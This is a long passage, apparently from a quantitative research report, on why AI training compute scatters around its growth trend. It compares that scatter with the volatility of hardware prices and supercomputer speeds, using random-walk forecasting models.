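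They will not always cancel. Suppose that, among developers releasing models in the same month, the number of chips typically varies by a factor of 4, training time by a factor of 2, chip speed by 1.6 and utilisation by 1.3. In OOM, these are standard deviations of 0.60, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.11. If the four vary independently, their variances add:

s = √(0.60² + 0.30² + 0.20² + 0.11²) = 0.71 OOM

With these invented figures, models typically deviate from the trend by a factor of 5, and differences in the number of chips account for 72% of the variance. If every model used the same number of chips, the typical deviation would fall to a factor of about 2.4 (0.38 orders of magnitude).

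The factors are unlikely to be independent, because a rich developer tends to have more chips, newer ones and engineers who use them well. If every pair of factors had a correlation of 0.5, the scatter in the example would rise to 1.0 OOM. A developer short of chips could instead train for longer, which would reduce the scatter.

The number of chips varies far more than this among notable models in general. The medical model MedBERT was trained on one chip for a week. GPT-4 used 25,000 times as many chips, a difference of 4.4 OOM before counting differences in chip speed or training time.

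### Clusters grow in steps

Developers add chips in large batches, when a new data centre opens or an old one expands. The largest AI data centre in Epoch AI's data had the computing power of 100,000 H100s in September 2024. The record stayed there for more than five months, then doubled to 200,000 in February 2025 and reached 300,000 that June.

Because clusters grow in steps, models tend to land above the trend just after an expansion and below it just before the next. If a developer's cluster grows by a factor F each time, and every model uses the whole cluster for equally long, the residuals spread evenly over a range of log₁₀ F. Their standard deviation is log₁₀ F / √12, which is 0.09 orders of magnitude for doublings and 0.29 for tenfold jumps. Even tenfold jumps would explain only about a sixth of the variance around the trend among frontier models.

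Developers can add much more scatter by dividing a cluster among several models after they build it. Lee (2025) calculated the largest site's monthly capacity in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*. A developer there could spend a month on one model with 20 times GPT-4's compute or on 20 models with GPT-4's compute, a difference of 1.3 OOM per model on the same hardware. Lee expects a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to fit more than 225 GPT-4-scale runs into a month by the end of 2027, which would widen the range to 2.4 OOM.

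The compute available at a single site is not a strict limit either. *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on the model, quotes OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, as saying that GPT-4.5 needed more compute than one cluster could provide, so OpenAI spread the run over several. This took extra engineering because the software used to train GPT-4 would not have worked unchanged.

### Fields start from different levels

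A whole field can also sit below the trend for years and then catch up. Training compute for notable language models grew 9.5x per year between June 2017 and May 2024, compared with 4.1x per year for all notable models since 2010. At that difference of 0.36 orders of magnitude (OOM) per year, the typical language model rose by about 2.5 OOM relative to the overall trend in seven years. If the language models were evenly spread over that period, this drift alone would give them a standard deviation of 0.7 OOM around the overall trend, even if each one lay exactly on the language-model trend.

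Epoch AI suggests that training compute for language models started low, grew quickly as the models became popular, and grew more slowly once the largest had reached the overall frontier. For the ten largest language models to date, the best estimate of when growth slowed is June 2020, close to the release of GPT-3, with a 90% interval from April 2019 to December 2021. Their compute then grew 5.0x per year (3.1x to 7.3x), similar to the frontier as a whole.

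Adding a kink improves the fit to these top language models by 15 BIC points and lowers the cross-validation error from 0.51 to 0.42, so it predicts left-out models better than the kink in the overall frontier does. But it worsens the fit to all notable language models by 10 points. The slowdown is therefore visible only among the largest language models, as the catching-up explanation predicts.

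However, the data before 2020 are sparse. Epoch AI had compute estimates for only 21 notable language models from before June 2017, so the top-ten rule could have exaggerated early growth here too. Language models as a group may have caught up around 2020, but the largest had reached the frontier earlier. In Epoch AI's current figures, Google's translator GNMT already held the training compute record across all AI models in late 2016.

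Companies may go through something similar. The training compute of Meta's largest models grew 7.1x per year from 2015, compared with 4.9x per year from 2012 for Google DeepMind's. That would fit Meta starting later and catching up, though the intervals overlap (4.8x to 10.1x for Meta and 3.8x to 6.1x for Google DeepMind).

### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

GPT-5 is the clearest case of a leading developer choosing a smaller model. OpenAI had increased training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-numbered GPT generation, but GPT-5, released in August 2025, very likely used less than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier, though the exact numbers are uncertain. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the decrease to better returns from post-training, the stages that follow pretraining.

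Until about September 2024, most language models used 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Researchers then developed methods for training "reasoning models" that made tripling post-training compute at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute. At a ratio of 100 to 1, tripling pretraining compute almost triples the total, while tripling post-training compute adds about 2%.

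Epoch AI estimates that the new methods could match a model's performance with about a tenth of its pretraining. In its illustration, a developer that had spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could get the same result by spending only $20 million on pretraining and the same amount on post-training. The tenfold saving is a rough estimate based on limited data, and it varies between benchmarks.

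This explains how OpenAI could do better with less compute, but not why it didn't use more. It could have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5, or trained a smaller model on enough data to use as much compute as GPT-4.5 did. Epoch AI argues that OpenAI lacked the time, the data and the compute for experiments. Post-training needs many trials, which take longer and cost more on a large model. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding, and people had been expecting GPT-5 since at least November 2023.

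The cost of running the model may have mattered too. OpenAI charged $75 per million input tokens for GPT-4.5, 15 times its price for GPT-4o, according to *GPT 4.5*. Epoch AI is unsure how much this mattered, because OpenAI could have trained a small, cheap model to imitate a large one.

All of this is an outsider's reconstruction. By one estimate, developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. If it started at 1% of pretraining compute, it would match pretraining after eight months, and further increases would then raise the total substantially. Epoch AI therefore expected the saving to be temporary and GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5.

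The forecast was correct. Bhatia (2026), in *Quanti calcoli servono per far funzionare l'intelligenza artificiale*, an Italian translation of a New York Times article, puts GPT-6 Astra's training compute at almost 1e27 FLOP, about five times the middle estimate for GPT-4.5 and twice the estimate for Grok 4. This only modestly supports the explanation behind the forecast, because OpenAI's growing stock of chips also gave reason to expect the same result. Epoch AI estimates that the company's computing power rose about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025.

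A trend line through GPT-4 that rises 4.2x per year reaches 6.6e26 FLOP by August 2025, when GPT-5 was released. If GPT-4.5 used about 2e26 FLOP, GPT-5 was at least 0.5 OOM below that line. Part of the gap exists because the line starts from GPT-4, which was unusually large for its date. The hundredfold increase over GPT-4 implied by the name "GPT-5" would have been well above trend, since compute growing 4.2x per year takes more than three years to increase that much. GPT-6 Astra was also at least 0.3 OOM below the line, which had reached about 2e27 FLOP by its release.

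GPT-5 was nonetheless the more capable model at many useful tasks, including coding and search. Epoch AI also found large benchmark gains between GPT-4 and GPT-5. A model with a low residual can therefore still be capable. It can also come from a large project, because training compute leaves out experiments. OpenAI's projected spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

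Many of GPT-5's competitors were also below trend. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its compute, while growth of 5x per year would have led to 56 times as much. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than three times GPT-4's compute but did not clearly beat the best competing models, and Transformer reports that observers did not consider Grok 4 markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.

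### What keeps models from landing far above

Epoch AI analyst Josh You told Transformer that a run of 1e27 FLOP in early 2025 would have occupied about half of OpenAI's roughly 500,000 chips for three months. Using every chip for nine months would have reached about 6e27 FLOP, only 0.8 orders of magnitude more, and left no chips for customers or experiments. No comparable limit keeps models from landing far below the trend, which helps explain why the distribution has a longer lower tail.

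Training cost grows in proportion to compute, so a run 1 OOM larger than Grok 4's, which cost around $500 million, would have cost around $5 billion at the same prices. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on all its compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. If budgets grow 4x per year, a training budget 10 times the usual size would become typical in about 1.7 years.

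A larger run also takes chips away from other work. Epoch AI concluded from media reports that experiments used most of OpenAI's compute in 2024. Sevilla's *Is a compute crunch coming?* found that customers' demand for tokens now appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to serve it.

Developers short of chips can train for longer, but the benefit eventually runs out. To finish by a given date, a longer run has to start earlier, with older algorithms and chips. If technology improves at a continuous rate g, a run of length T is worth

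T × e^(−gT)

which is greatest when T = 1/g. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve 3x per year and hardware price-performance 1.35x. Together that is 4.05x, so g = ln 4.05 = 1.40 per year and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. The 90% interval runs from 6 to 14 months.

This limit is soft. By the same formula, a run half the best length loses only 18% of the maximum value, and one twice the best length loses 26%. With the same chips, however, the longer run uses four times as much compute as the shorter one, so two developers could make almost equally sensible choices and end up 0.6 OOM apart.

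### What could move the line itself

Some causes affect most leading developers at once, so they shift the trend itself as well as individual models. One was the shift to post-training, which Epoch AI expected to slow the growth of compute only temporarily. The limit on how long training runs can last could have a longer effect. Training times for the largest language models have grown 1.4x per year since 2020 and should reach the limit around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. If runs stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, growth in the training compute of frontier models would fall from 4.2x to about 2.7x per year. Developers could make up the difference by adding chips faster or by combining more data centres.

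Whether developers can add chips faster depends on supply, which has also deviated sharply from its trend. In Epoch AI's sales data, new AI chips supplied the computing power of about 91,000 H100s in the last quarter of 2022 and 534,000 a year later, a sixfold rise. H100s made up most of the increase. Juniewicz and You reported in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) that quarterly additions have grown about 2.5x per year since 2024.

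Growth in additions may have slowed further since then, but Epoch AI notes that the evidence is not statistically significant and could reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had started shipping Rubin, its next generation, but had recorded no sales of it by July. The supply of finished chips also depends on advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, which were the bottlenecks in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

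The average compute of the ten largest models grew at nearly the same rate before and after the surge of 2023. One reason could be that leading developers use only part of the world's chips, so their compute can grow at a different rate from the total supply. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five best-equipped developers together had less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had 15% to 20%.

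Two companies that together hold 20% of the world's compute can grow faster than the total supply, but not for long. If their compute quadruples every year while the world's total triples, they will hold about 80% within five years. After that, 4x annual growth would require investment in AI chips and data centres to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027.

If the leading developers' compute instead grew 2.5x per year, and training runs stopped getting longer, training compute would rise by about 0.40 orders of magnitude (OOM) per year instead of 0.62. After three years, a model on the new trend would be 0.7 OOM below the old trend, about as far as a typical frontier model is from the trend today.

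## How do hardware series deviate from their own trends?

In a typical year, the prices of transistors, memory chips and hard disks deviate by 0.10 to 0.17 OOM from their average rate of decline, and they do not make up the difference soon afterwards. The speed of the world's fastest supercomputer varies more from year to year but keeps returning to a trend line, whose slope fell in about 2013.

If deviations from the trend fade, a forecaster can largely ignore the latest one. If they are permanent, they accumulate, so a forecast for ten years ahead is much less certain than one for next year.

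### A random walk with drift

The standard statistical account treats deviations as permanent. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, collected yearly costs for 66 technologies and kept the 53 with a statistically significant improvement, which range from transistors to beer. They modelled each one as a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

n(t) = v(t) + θ v(t−1)

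Here y(t) is the natural logarithm of the cost in year t. The drift μ is the average yearly change in y, which is negative when costs fall. The shock n(t) is the rest of the change in year t, and its standard deviation K is the volatility. Multiplying a natural logarithm by 0.434 converts it to OOM.

In the second equation, each year's shock v(t) is an independent random draw, and θ is the share of it that recurs a year later. If θ = 0.5, a price that falls 10% more than expected this year will tend to fall about 5% more than expected next year. If θ = 0, none of the shock carries over.

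In the model, the cost has no tendency to return to its old path. If a shortage leaves memory prices 20% higher than expected and θ is zero, the best forecast is that they will stay 20% above the old path indefinitely.

### Why errors grow with the horizon

Suppose a forecaster knows the last m yearly changes, averages them and extends that average τ years from the latest cost. If shocks are unrelated, the variance of the forecast error is

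K² × (τ + τ² / m)

The first term comes from future shocks, each of which adds K². The second comes from uncertainty about the drift, which is estimated as the average of m changes and so has a standard error of K / √m. This error enters the forecast every year, so after τ years it has grown to τK / √m, and the second term is the square of that.

Uncertainty about the drift eventually dominates because its term grows with τ², while the other grows with τ. The two are equal when the forecast reaches as far ahead as the data reach back (τ = m). In a 20-year forecast, uncertainty about the drift accounts for 80% of the variance if the data contain five past changes, and 35% if they contain 37.

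A positive θ makes the errors larger, because shocks reinforce each other. The variance becomes

K² / (1 + θ²) × [−2θ + (1 + 2(m − 1)θ / m + θ²) × (τ + τ² / m)]

For long horizons and long histories, the correction in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) simplifies to multiplying the simple formula by (1 + θ)² / (1 + θ²). This factor is 1.5 for θ = 0.25 and 1.9 for θ = 0.63.

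The table applies these formulas to transistor prices, which have a volatility of 0.10 OOM. It gives the standard deviation of the forecast error in OOM, treating the volatility as known.

| Years ahead | 37 past changes, θ = 0 | 5 past changes, θ = 0 | 37 past changes, θ = 0.63 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.37 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.58 | 1.04 | 0.79 |

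The length of the price history hardly affects a forecast of next year's price, but a short history raises the typical error of a 20-year forecast from about 4x to 11x.

### Testing the model on past forecasts

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by hindcasting, which means forecasting from only the data before a past date and comparing the result with what happened. Each forecast used only six years of data, or five year-to-year changes, because a short window allowed as many tests as possible. They started from every feasible year and obtained 6,391 forecasts for horizons of up to 20 years.

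Raw errors can't be compared across technologies. A 30% miss would be extraordinary for the price of milk, whose volatility is 0.02 in natural logs, but ordinary for DRAM, the main type of computer memory, whose volatility is 0.38. Farmer and Lafond therefore divided each error by the technology's estimated volatility and by the growth in error that the formula predicts for that horizon. If the model is right, the rescaled errors should all follow one curve, a Student t distribution. This resembles a bell curve but has fatter tails, because five changes give only a rough estimate of the volatility.

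The errors fell close to that curve, provided θ was large enough. With θ = 0, the predicted squared errors were too small by a factor of about two. The best match was θ = 0.63, which also reproduced how the errors grew with the horizon. In data sets simulated with that value, chance alone produced a misfit as large as the real one 16% to 21% of the time.

When Farmer and Lafond estimated θ separately for each technology, the weighted average was 0.25, well below 0.63. Simulations with θ = 0.25 matched the real errors poorly.

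The lower figure may not reflect any real momentum in prices. Many of the yearly costs are averages over the year, and averaging makes successive changes correlated even when the underlying price is a pure random walk. The correlation is then 1/4, which corresponds to θ = 0.27, almost exactly the average in the data.

The higher figure could reflect something the model leaves out, such as changes in the drift. Farmer and Lafond did not model breaks in the trend, but their hindcast errors include the effects of breaks. But frequent large breaks seem unlikely, because using longer histories, of up to 16 changes, reduced the errors about as much as it would if the drift were constant.

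Lafond and colleagues repeated the exercise with 51 of the technologies. The correlation that best matched the errors varied with the window and horizon, which they took as a sign that some part of the model was wrong. They instead used the simple average of the individual estimates, which was θ = 0.23 for the time-trend model. Long-range forecast errors are only about 15% wider with θ = 0.63 than with θ = 0.23.

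The sample makes the results look better than they might for a new technology, because Farmer and Lafond dropped technologies without clear improvement and took the rest from published studies of technologies that someone thought worth tracking. Even so, costs at the longest horizons fell slightly less than forecast. The bias was not statistically significant for horizons of up to 11 years.

### How volatile are computing prices?

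Four of the 53 series are for computing or electronic hardware. The table gives their values over the full period and shows the drift as a rate of decline.

| Series | Years of data | Decline per year (natural log) | Volatility (natural log) | Decline per year (OOM) | Volatility (OOM) | θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 38 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| DRAM | 37 | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
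| Hard disks | 20 | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.14 | −0.15 |
| Laser diodes | 13 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.37 |

Transistor prices fell by 39% in an average year, and a typical shock equaled about half a year of progress. For DRAM, a typical shock equaled about ten months of progress. These figures probably overstate the volatility of engineering progress, because prices can also move for reasons unrelated to technology, such as shortages and price wars.

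Estimates from short series are sensitive to single data points. When Lafond and colleagues dropped one year of the laser diode series because production data were missing, the estimated decline fell from 0.36 to 0.29 per year and the estimated volatility fell from 0.29 to 0.20.

Technologies that improve faster also tend to be more volatile. Farmer and Lafond fitted

K = 0.02 + 0.76 × (rate of decline)

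with an R-squared of 0.87. They knew of no prior reason to expect this, and suggested that investors may face a trade-off between risk and return, or that fast improvement amplifies fluctuations. A 2016 simulation study reports a similar regularity: *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) lists noise proportional to the rate of improvement among the known features of technological change.

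The R-squared is high in large part because of five fast-improving series, the four in the table and DNA sequencing. The other 48 technologies all improved by 0.12 or less per year. The relation is also imprecise for individual technologies. For transistors, it predicts a volatility of 0.40, two-thirds more than the actual figure. But the pattern does not depend on the fast series alone, since a second fit, on logarithmic scales that give the slow technologies more weight, still has an R-squared of 0.73.

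Surges in production explain little of the shocks. Lafond and colleagues tested an alternative to the time trend, Wright's law, under which costs fall by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Accounting for cumulative production reduced the unexplained volatility of transistor prices only from 0.240 to 0.226 and that of DRAM prices from 0.383 to 0.380, and it increased the volatility for hard disks.

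### A fixed line with temporary noise

The traditional alternative is the log-linear fit, which assumes that noise in one year does not carry over to the next. Statisticians call such a series trend-stationary. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues took this approach in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013). They compared six formulas for predicting the costs of 62 technologies, most of which Farmer and Lafond later used as well, and found that two of the formulas, the plain exponential trend and Wright's law, performed almost equally well.

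Forecast errors grow much faster with the forecast horizon if prices follow a random walk than if they vary independently around a fixed line. For a series of 38 yearly prices, the typical error of a ten-year forecast is 3.5 times that of a one-year forecast under a random walk, but only 4% larger under independent variation around a fixed line.

The hindcasts by Nagy and colleagues fit the second picture better, although their forecasts came from fixed lines. They took the square root of the absolute value of each error, measured in OOM. On average, this square root started at 0.16 to 0.19 and rose by about 0.025 with each year of the forecast horizon. With a starting value of 0.17, the typical error is about 0.04 OOM after one year, 0.18 after ten and 0.45 after twenty. The error grows 4.6-fold between the first year and the tenth. If the series were trend-stationary, it would grow 1.6-fold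 for lines fitted to ten years of data and 2.7-fold for lines fitted to five.

Nagy and colleagues considered starting each forecast from the latest cost, as a random walk requires. They used the fitted line instead, for consistency with earlier research and because it gave more stable errors. Farmer and Lafond later reported that forecasts from the fitted line were less accurate on average at short horizons.

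The cost of solar power had risen in the years before 2009, when the data used by Nagy and colleagues end. Their forecast therefore drops sharply in the first year, back to the long-run trend. A random walk would have started from the higher cost and declined at the usual rate, so its later forecasts would all have been higher too.

### How to tell the two apart

The most direct evidence is the correlation between one year's change and the next. If deviations from a fixed line last only a year, an unusually high price will be followed by an unusually large fall. Subtracting one year's equation from the next gives

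y(t) − y(t−1) = μ + e(t) − e(t−1)

which is the random-walk model with θ = −1. An estimate near −1 therefore points to a fixed line, while one near zero or above points to lasting shocks.

The estimates for transistors and DRAM are 0.19 and 0.14, with standard errors of roughly 0.16. One-year noise around a fixed line would give −1, so it clearly doesn't describe these series. Five of the 53 technologies, including beer and phenol, have estimates of −1, but none of the five is a computing series or has more than 18 years of data. Farmer and Lafond treated estimates at either extreme as signs of a problem with the model or the estimation.

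This test cannot rule out deviations that fade slowly. If half of each deviation disappeared every five years, θ would be about −0.07, which is too small to distinguish from zero with 38 years of prices. Formal tests for a random walk have the same weakness, and Farmer and Lafond considered most of their series too short for such tests.

Another check is the Durbin–Watson statistic, which compares each residual with the one before. It is close to 2 when neighbouring residuals are unrelated and approaches 0 when deviations persist. A value below the fit's R-squared suggests that the line may fit well only because both variables are trending. Lafond and colleagues found such values for about half of their technologies. Their regressions used cumulative production instead of time, but production usually grew so steadily that the two are nearly interchangeable.

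### Averages, single products and records

The price series above are industry averages, which smooth out differences between products. Series closer to AI usually track individual chips or record-holding machines, and what a deviation means depends on what the series tracks.

*Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of frontier in the memory speeds of commercial products. The annual frontier is the 99th percentile of products released in a given year, so it can fall if that year's products are poor. The cumulative frontier is the best level reached so far, so it can only rise or stay flat.

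*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) fits log-linear trends both to individual chips and to the top chip of each year. It ranks chips by their average peak speed in three number formats and includes only those with a published launch price. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) cites an earlier finding that the price-performance of GPUs used in machine learning doubled about every two years, or 0.15 OOM per year. Specialised features, such as hardware for lower-precision numbers, added as much as another order of magnitude.

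Those features can arrive all at once. According to NVIDIA's specifications, the P100 chip of April 2016 could perform 21 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. The V100, announced 13 months later with new circuits for matrix multiplication, could perform 125 trillion, an increase of 0.77 OOM.

The gain was permanent, as later chips built on it. From the V100 to the B200 of March 2024, peak speed rose another 18-fold, or 0.18 OOM per year. At that rate, the V100's jump equaled about four years of progress. The chips in between stayed close to a line joining those two, with the A100 0.16 OOM below it and the H100 almost exactly on it. Five flagship chips are too few to estimate volatility reliably, but they show that a hardware series can be smooth for years and still contain one very large shock.

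### The fastest supercomputers

The Top500 list has ranked the world's supercomputers twice a year since June 1993 by how fast they solve a large system of linear equations. The fastest machine on the first list performed 59.7 billion operations per second. In June 2025, the fastest was El Capitan, which performed 1.74 billion billion per second, about 29 million times as many.

The table gives straight-line fits to the speed of the fastest machine on each June list.

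| Period | Growth per year | R-squared | Residual standard deviation (OOM) | Durbin–Watson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 to 2025 | 1.76x | 0.98 | 0.30 | 0.6 |
| 1993 to 2013 | 1.92x | 0.99 | 0.18 | 1.9 |
| 2013 to 2025 | 1.45x | 0.96 | 0.13 | 2.0 |

Over the whole period, the statistic of 0.6 makes the series look like a random walk, but splitting the series at 2013 removes almost all of the persistence. A single trend line lies below the actual speeds in the middle years and above them at both ends, so its residuals keep the same sign for years, even though deviations from the separate trends before and after 2013 are short-lived. One change of slope can therefore make a trend-stationary series look like a random walk.

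Japan's Earth Simulator is an example of a deviation that faded. In June 2002, it was five times as fast as the previous year's leader and 0.32 OOM above the trend line for 1993 to 2013. Two years later, it was still the fastest machine, but the trend line had risen and it was now 0.25 OOM below.

Some of this reversion occurs because the series tracks records. A machine keeps first place until someone builds a faster one, so a big leap is often followed by several flat years. The yearly changes are therefore uneven, with a standard deviation of 0.23 OOM, about as large as the average gain. In six of the 32 years, the top speed did not change.

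The 2013 break date was also chosen by looking at the data, which makes the two lines seem to fit better than they do. But the slowdown is large. If the leading machine had kept improving at 1.92x per year after 2013, it would have been about 50 times as fast as El Capitan by June 2025.

### Changes in the trend itself

The assumption of constant drift is the part of the random-walk model most likely to fail over long periods. *Forecasting technological progress* (Lafond, 2025) brings together a decade of research using such models, including the 2017 test on 51 technologies. That test again found forecast errors consistent with lasting shocks and lowered the estimated correlation between them. Both tests used series that mostly cover less than 40 years.

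Longer series show clear changes in growth rate. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2011) examined six measures of progress in storing, transmitting and processing information, five of which go back to the 19th century, and rejected a constant exponential rate for all six. According to *What Next?*, a 1999 overview of computing research, growth in computing performance per dollar also accelerated, with a doubling every seven years from 1890 to 1960 and every 2.3 years from 1955 to 1985.

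Growth can also level off. In *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026) found that 120 mature technologies, from canals to mobile phones, spread along very similar S-curves. Their data measure adoption, which has a natural ceiling, so the result does not apply directly to prices or speeds.

When a trend's growth rate changes, a forecast can miss by more than the error formula predicts. A 1955 forecast that extended the older computing trend by 30 years would have underestimated performance per dollar in 1985 by about 2.6 orders of magnitude. For 65 years of history and volatility equal to that of transistor prices, the formula gives that forecast a standard deviation of only 0.7 orders of magnitude.

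## Do deviations in training compute behave like those in hardware?

The compute used in the largest known training run grows much like the speed of the fastest supercomputer, in jumps separated by flat years. The deviation caused by a jump seems to fade within about three years, while a change in the growth rate lasts longer. These findings are based on only ten yearly changes, which are too few to rule out permanent deviations. Comparisons below without a named source are original calculations from published estimates.

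Notable models have a scatter of 1.81 OOM and transistor prices have a yearly volatility of 0.10 OOM, but these figures measure different things, so their ratio does not show that AI is 18 times as erratic. The first is how far separate projects lie from the trend, and the second is how much an average over many products changes from year to year. A country's average house price, for example, may rise by a steady 4% a year even though its most expensive houses cost a hundred times as much as its cheapest.

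### Why yearly averages of AI models mislead

Averaging the AI models by year would also give one value per year, but that value depends on which projects happen to enter the database. If n models scatter around the trend with standard deviation s, their average has a standard error of s / √n. For the change between two years, the standard error is

s × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

Epoch AI's list has 20 notable models from 2017 and 62 from 2021. With 20 models in each of two successive years, the sampling error in the change in average compute is 0.57 OOM, almost a year of growth. With 62 in each, it is 0.33 OOM. Even if the true trend were smooth, sampling error would make the yearly averages about two to six times as volatile as transistor or memory prices. Reducing this error to 0.10 OOM would take about 650 models a year.

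Sampling noise can also make a series seem to return to its trend. If the 2022 sample happens to contain unusually large models, the measured change will be too high for 2022 and too low by the same amount for 2023. This kind of noise gives successive changes a correlation of −0.5, as would real deviations from a fixed trend line that lasted only one year. The yearly averages could therefore show this pattern even if real deviations were permanent.

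DataHub's *Epoch Data on AI Models*, a repackaged copy of the database, contains an extreme example. The median notable model of 2024 used about 44 times as much compute as the 2023 median, a rise of 1.64 OOM. DataHub presents this as a dramatic acceleration, but the largest known training run did not grow in 2024. The long-run trend explains about 0.6 OOM of the rise in the median. With 62 models a year, the change in the median would have a sampling error of about 0.4 OOM, so chance alone would rarely produce the remaining 1.0 OOM. Selection probably contributed, since models trained with less compute often enter the database later.

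### Single models and single chips

One fair comparison is between individual AI models and individual pieces of hardware, each measured against its own trend. The table compares NVIDIA's P100, V100, A100, H100 and B200 chips by peak speed on 16-bit numbers.

| Group | Scatter (OOM) | Growth (OOM per year) | Scatter in years of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable AI models | 1.81 | 0.62 | 2.9 |
| Frontier AI models without AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero | 0.73 | 0.72 | 1.0 |
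| Five flagship NVIDIA chips, 2016 to 2024 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.9 |

Frontier models scatter about three times as widely around their trend as flagship chips do around theirs, but their compute also grows about three times as fast, so the two scatters are nearly equal when measured in years of growth. The estimate for chips is rough because it uses only five of them. If their residuals are normally distributed, the 95% interval for their scatter is 0.12 to 0.81 OOM. Most of the chips' scatter comes from the jump between the P100 and the V100.

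Flagship chips, like frontier models, are a selected group. A full catalogue of graphics chips would vary much more in speed, since manufacturers also sell small, cheap ones. Competition mainly narrows differences in speed per dollar. If one chip did a tenth as much work per dollar as its rivals, few customers would buy it, and its maker would have to cut the price or withdraw it.

Rival chips can therefore end up with similar speeds. The TPU v3, which Google uses and rents out, has a peak speed of 123 trillion operations per second, and NVIDIA's V100 has one of 125 trillion. Their successors, the TPU v4 and A100, reach 275 and 312 trillion, a difference of only 0.05 OOM.

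Training budgets face no such pressure to converge. A small model can be useful for a narrow task, and a laboratory does not lose its customers because another laboratory trained a model a thousand times larger. *Compute-intensive models*, an Epoch AI table from early 2025, includes two language models released less than four months apart in 2024 and trained on the same type of chip. Stability AI trained Stable LM 2 12B on 384 H100s, using 2.9e23 FLOP. Meta trained Llama 3.1-405B on 16,384 H100s, using 3.8e25 FLOP, or 130 times as much.

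The number of chips accounts for a factor of 43, and the rest comes from using each chip for longer or more efficiently. More generally, if developers' operations per dollar varied by 0.2 orders of magnitude, independently of their budgets, this would explain only about 1% of the variance among notable models.

Supercomputers resemble training runs more than chips do, because their speed depends on how much a government or company decides to spend as well as on the cost of hardware. A small country can buy a machine far slower than the world leader and still find it useful. Supercomputer data are therefore the best hardware series to compare with the data on AI training compute.

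### The largest training run of each year

The record for training compute at the end of each year gives a series of the same kind for AI. AlphaGo Fan held the record in 2015, Google's translation system GNMT in 2016 and GPT-3 in 2020. FLAN 137B, a Google language model, held it in 2021, followed by Minerva in 2022 and Gemini 1.0 Ultra in 2023. No model from 2024 exceeded Gemini Ultra in *Compute-intensive models*. Grok 4 held the record at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI still listed it as the largest known run in September 2026.

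The values for 2017 and 2018 are less certain. The record rose about 1.3-fold between GNMT and the Megatron models of September 2019. The table places that rise in 2018, but placing it in 2017 would not change the standard deviation.

For the end of 2019, the record must lie above 2.3e22 FLOP, the geometric mean of the ten largest models. It should also lie below 1e23 FLOP. Rahman, Owen and You (2024) found in *Tracking large-scale AI models* that only AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero had passed that level before Google's chatbot Meena in 2020. The table uses the geometric mean of these two bounds, 4.8e22 FLOP.

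The last column includes AlphaGo Zero at its early estimate of about 2.1e23 FLOP, which made it the record holder from 2017 until GPT-3. The other columns leave out AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, which gives the same result as using Epoch AI's current, much lower estimates for them.

| End of year | Record without the two programs (FLOP) | Change (OOM) | Change with the early AlphaGo Zero estimate (OOM) |
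|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 3.8e20 | | |
| 2016 | 6.6e21 | 1.24 | 1.24 |
| 2017 | 6.6e21 | 0 | 1.50 |
| 2018 | 8.6e21 | 0.11 | 0 |
| 2019 | 4.8e22 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 2020 | 3.1e23 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| 2021 | 2.0e24 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 2022 | 2.7e24 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 2023 | 5.0e25 | 1.27 | 1.27 |
| 2024 | 5.0e25 | 0 | 0 |
| 2025 | 5.0e26 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Without the two programs, the record barely grew in four of the ten years and grew at least fivefold in each of the other six. The average growth of 0.61 OOM, or 4.1x, per year therefore describes any particular year poorly.

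Dividing the standard deviation of the yearly changes by their average lets us compare series that grow at different speeds. A ratio of 1 means a typical shock is as large as an average year's progress. The price figures come from Farmer and Lafond, converted from natural logarithms.

| Series | Average yearly progress (OOM) | Volatility (OOM) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest training run, without the two programs | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.83 |
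| Largest training run, with the early AlphaGo Zero estimate | 0.61 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Fastest supercomputer | 0.23 | 0.23 | 1.0 |
| DRAM prices | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.84 |
| Laser diode prices | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Hard disk prices | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.55 |
| Transistor prices | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.48 |

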